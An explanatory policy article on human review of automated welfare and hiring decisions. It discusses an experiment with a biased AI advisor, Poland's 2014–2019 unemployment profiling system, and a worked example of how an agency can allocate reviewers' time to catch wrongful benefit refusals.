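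The reviewers rejected nearly half of the advice, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but they were no more likely to reject it when it came from the discriminatory AI. If 100 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers reject 45 per cent without being able to tell which ones are wrong, they stop 45 wrong recommendations but also reject 405 good ones. Their many overrides would make them look independent, even though they would have done more harm than good.

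Changing the AI had more effect than adding a human. Participants with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but their bias by nationality remained. They also tended to accept suggestions that suited their discriminatory preferences, especially suggestions that favoured people like themselves. This resembles selective adherence. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the research centre, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

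Some participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests before fairness. A benefits official has different duties and no profits to protect, so she might act differently. But she would find it just as hard to spot discrimination one file at a time.

### Poland's unemployment profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland had to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could receive. Software calculated the profile, and the counsellor who interviewed the person could change it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles. About half of the counsellors had never changed one.

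The software simply added up points for the answers to 24 questions, and a person with a higher total was considered harder to employ. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that more than 22 points put someone in the second profile and more than 59 in the third. The answer that the job centre should find the person work scored 7 points, so a man with 55 points from the other questions would move from the second profile to the third if his counsellor recorded that answer. The software also gave every woman one extra point, so a woman who gave the same answers as a man with 59 points would have been placed in the third profile, while he would have been placed in the second.

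About a third of unemployed people were in the third profile, and in practice most of them had no access to training, subsidised jobs or other programmes. The profile did give them free health insurance without requiring them to look for work, so some may have been content with it.

Counsellors had little time to question the result. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December, an interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions that the software could not fill in from existing records. One office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day. Some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer.

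Staff also had reasons to leave the profile unchanged. They could accept it without further work, but had to type a justification to change it. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

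Poor information made errors harder to see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, and one counsellor said she recorded some homeless people's problem as "too much competition". The people she interviewed could not see the possible answers or check which ones she had chosen. They also had no right to appeal against the profile, so a counsellor might never learn of a mistake. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

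The 0.58 per cent figure leaves out the influence counsellors had on the other 99.42 per cent of decisions. They chose how to ask the questions and which answer to record, and some decided in advance that a homeless person belonged in the third profile. Much of their discretion had shifted to these earlier choices, which nobody logged.

The figure also does not mean that the profiles were right. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a statistical model and fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of the results of their analysis.

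Many staff themselves doubted profiling. In the government's evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called it useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed. Automation bias is therefore an incomplete explanation, because officials can pass on a result they do not trust if correcting it takes time and may get them into trouble. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system published in July 2025, likewise criticises earlier research for concentrating on people's cognitive limits. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affect how well front-line staff can oversee software.

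Other institutions found the faults that individual reviewers could not fix. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use, and the government then abolished the system. This supports Green's argument for scrutinising the whole system, though it happened only after the tool had been sorting people for years.

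### Spreading review or concentrating it

A calculation shows how much the number of errors caught can depend on where an agency uses its reviewers' time. Suppose software decides 40,000 benefit applications a year and refuses 6,000 of them. Ten per cent of the refusals (600) and 5 per cent of the approvals (1,700) are wrong. The agency has 4,000 hours for review, enough for six minutes on every decision (slightly longer than the average Polish interview) or 40 minutes on every refusal. The detection rates in the table are assumptions.

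| | Six minutes on every decision | 40 minutes on every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 40,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of errors that reviewers detect | 10% | 60% |
| Wrong refusals caught | 60 | 360 |
| Wrong approvals caught | 170 | 0 |
| All errors caught | 230 | 360 |

With the same staff, reviewing only refusals catches six times as many of the errors that leave someone without an income. This advantage does not depend on the exact detection rates. If a six-minute review caught 20 per cent of errors, the agency would find more errors by spreading its time across all decisions, 460 rather than 360, but only 120 of them would be wrong refusals. Spreading the time would catch as many wrong refusals as reviewing only refusals if a six-minute review caught the same share of errors as a 40-minute one.

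Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. Suppose they do so in 2 per cent of the correct decisions they see. If they review every decision, they refuse 646 people whom the software had rightly approved and approve only 60 whom it had wrongly refused. If they review only refusals, they wrongly approve 108 people but don't refuse anyone the software had approved. Hurried review of mostly accurate decisions can therefore leave claimants worse off than no review.

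If reviewers check only refusals, nobody looks at the 1,700 wrong approvals. To reduce this problem, the agency could set aside 200 hours to check 300 randomly chosen approvals for 40 minutes each. At the assumed rates, reviewers would find about nine of the 15 errors in that sample, enough to notice a sharp rise in the error rate. The time spent on each refusal would fall only from 40 minutes to 38.

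### What reviewers need

The higher detection rate in the example assumes that reviewers can use the extra time well. To do so, they need the authority to overrule the software, information from other sources, and a way to learn which errors they miss.

Polish counsellors could formally override the score, but doing so took effort and carried a risk. Allegheny County also asks for a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override a score, yet its staff still corrected many errors, so paperwork alone need not stop people from intervening. One likely reason for the difference is that Allegheny staff could compare the score with the details of the report about the child, whereas the Polish score depended largely on what the counsellor had just entered.

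A hurried reviewer has little chance to look beyond the recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier research which found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on software. Agencies may also underestimate how much time staff have for review. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in European welfare services, reports that caseworkers have to adapt to new systems while their tasks and responsibilities are also changing.

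The earlier research also found that people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions to others. In Poland, fear of supervisors seems to have had the opposite effect, perhaps because counsellors had to justify only the profiles they changed. If supervisors also asked them to explain a random sample of the profiles they had accepted, agreeing with the software would no longer be the safe choice.

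Independent information is most useful if reviewers consider it before they see the recommendation. Green describes asking people for a preliminary decision first as one of the more promising ways to improve human review. An official assessing the warehouse worker's sickness benefit could read the medical certificate, ask her what lifting the "lighter work" involves and record a provisional view before the software shows its proposed refusal. An official who starts with a high-risk label, as in the Dutch childcare cases, may look for facts that confirm it.

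Experience with a system may not teach people when to distrust it. Walter cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. In the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Specific information about a system's mistakes may help more. In another experiment, decision-makers who learned about a system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, but telling them they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect.

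An agency can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by mixing files with known errors into the normal queue. If reviewers catch the errors in five of 50 such files, their detection rate is probably between 3 and 22 per cent, well below the 60 per cent assumed for the 40-minute review. The agency can then show reviewers the 45 files they got wrong and test them again with new files.
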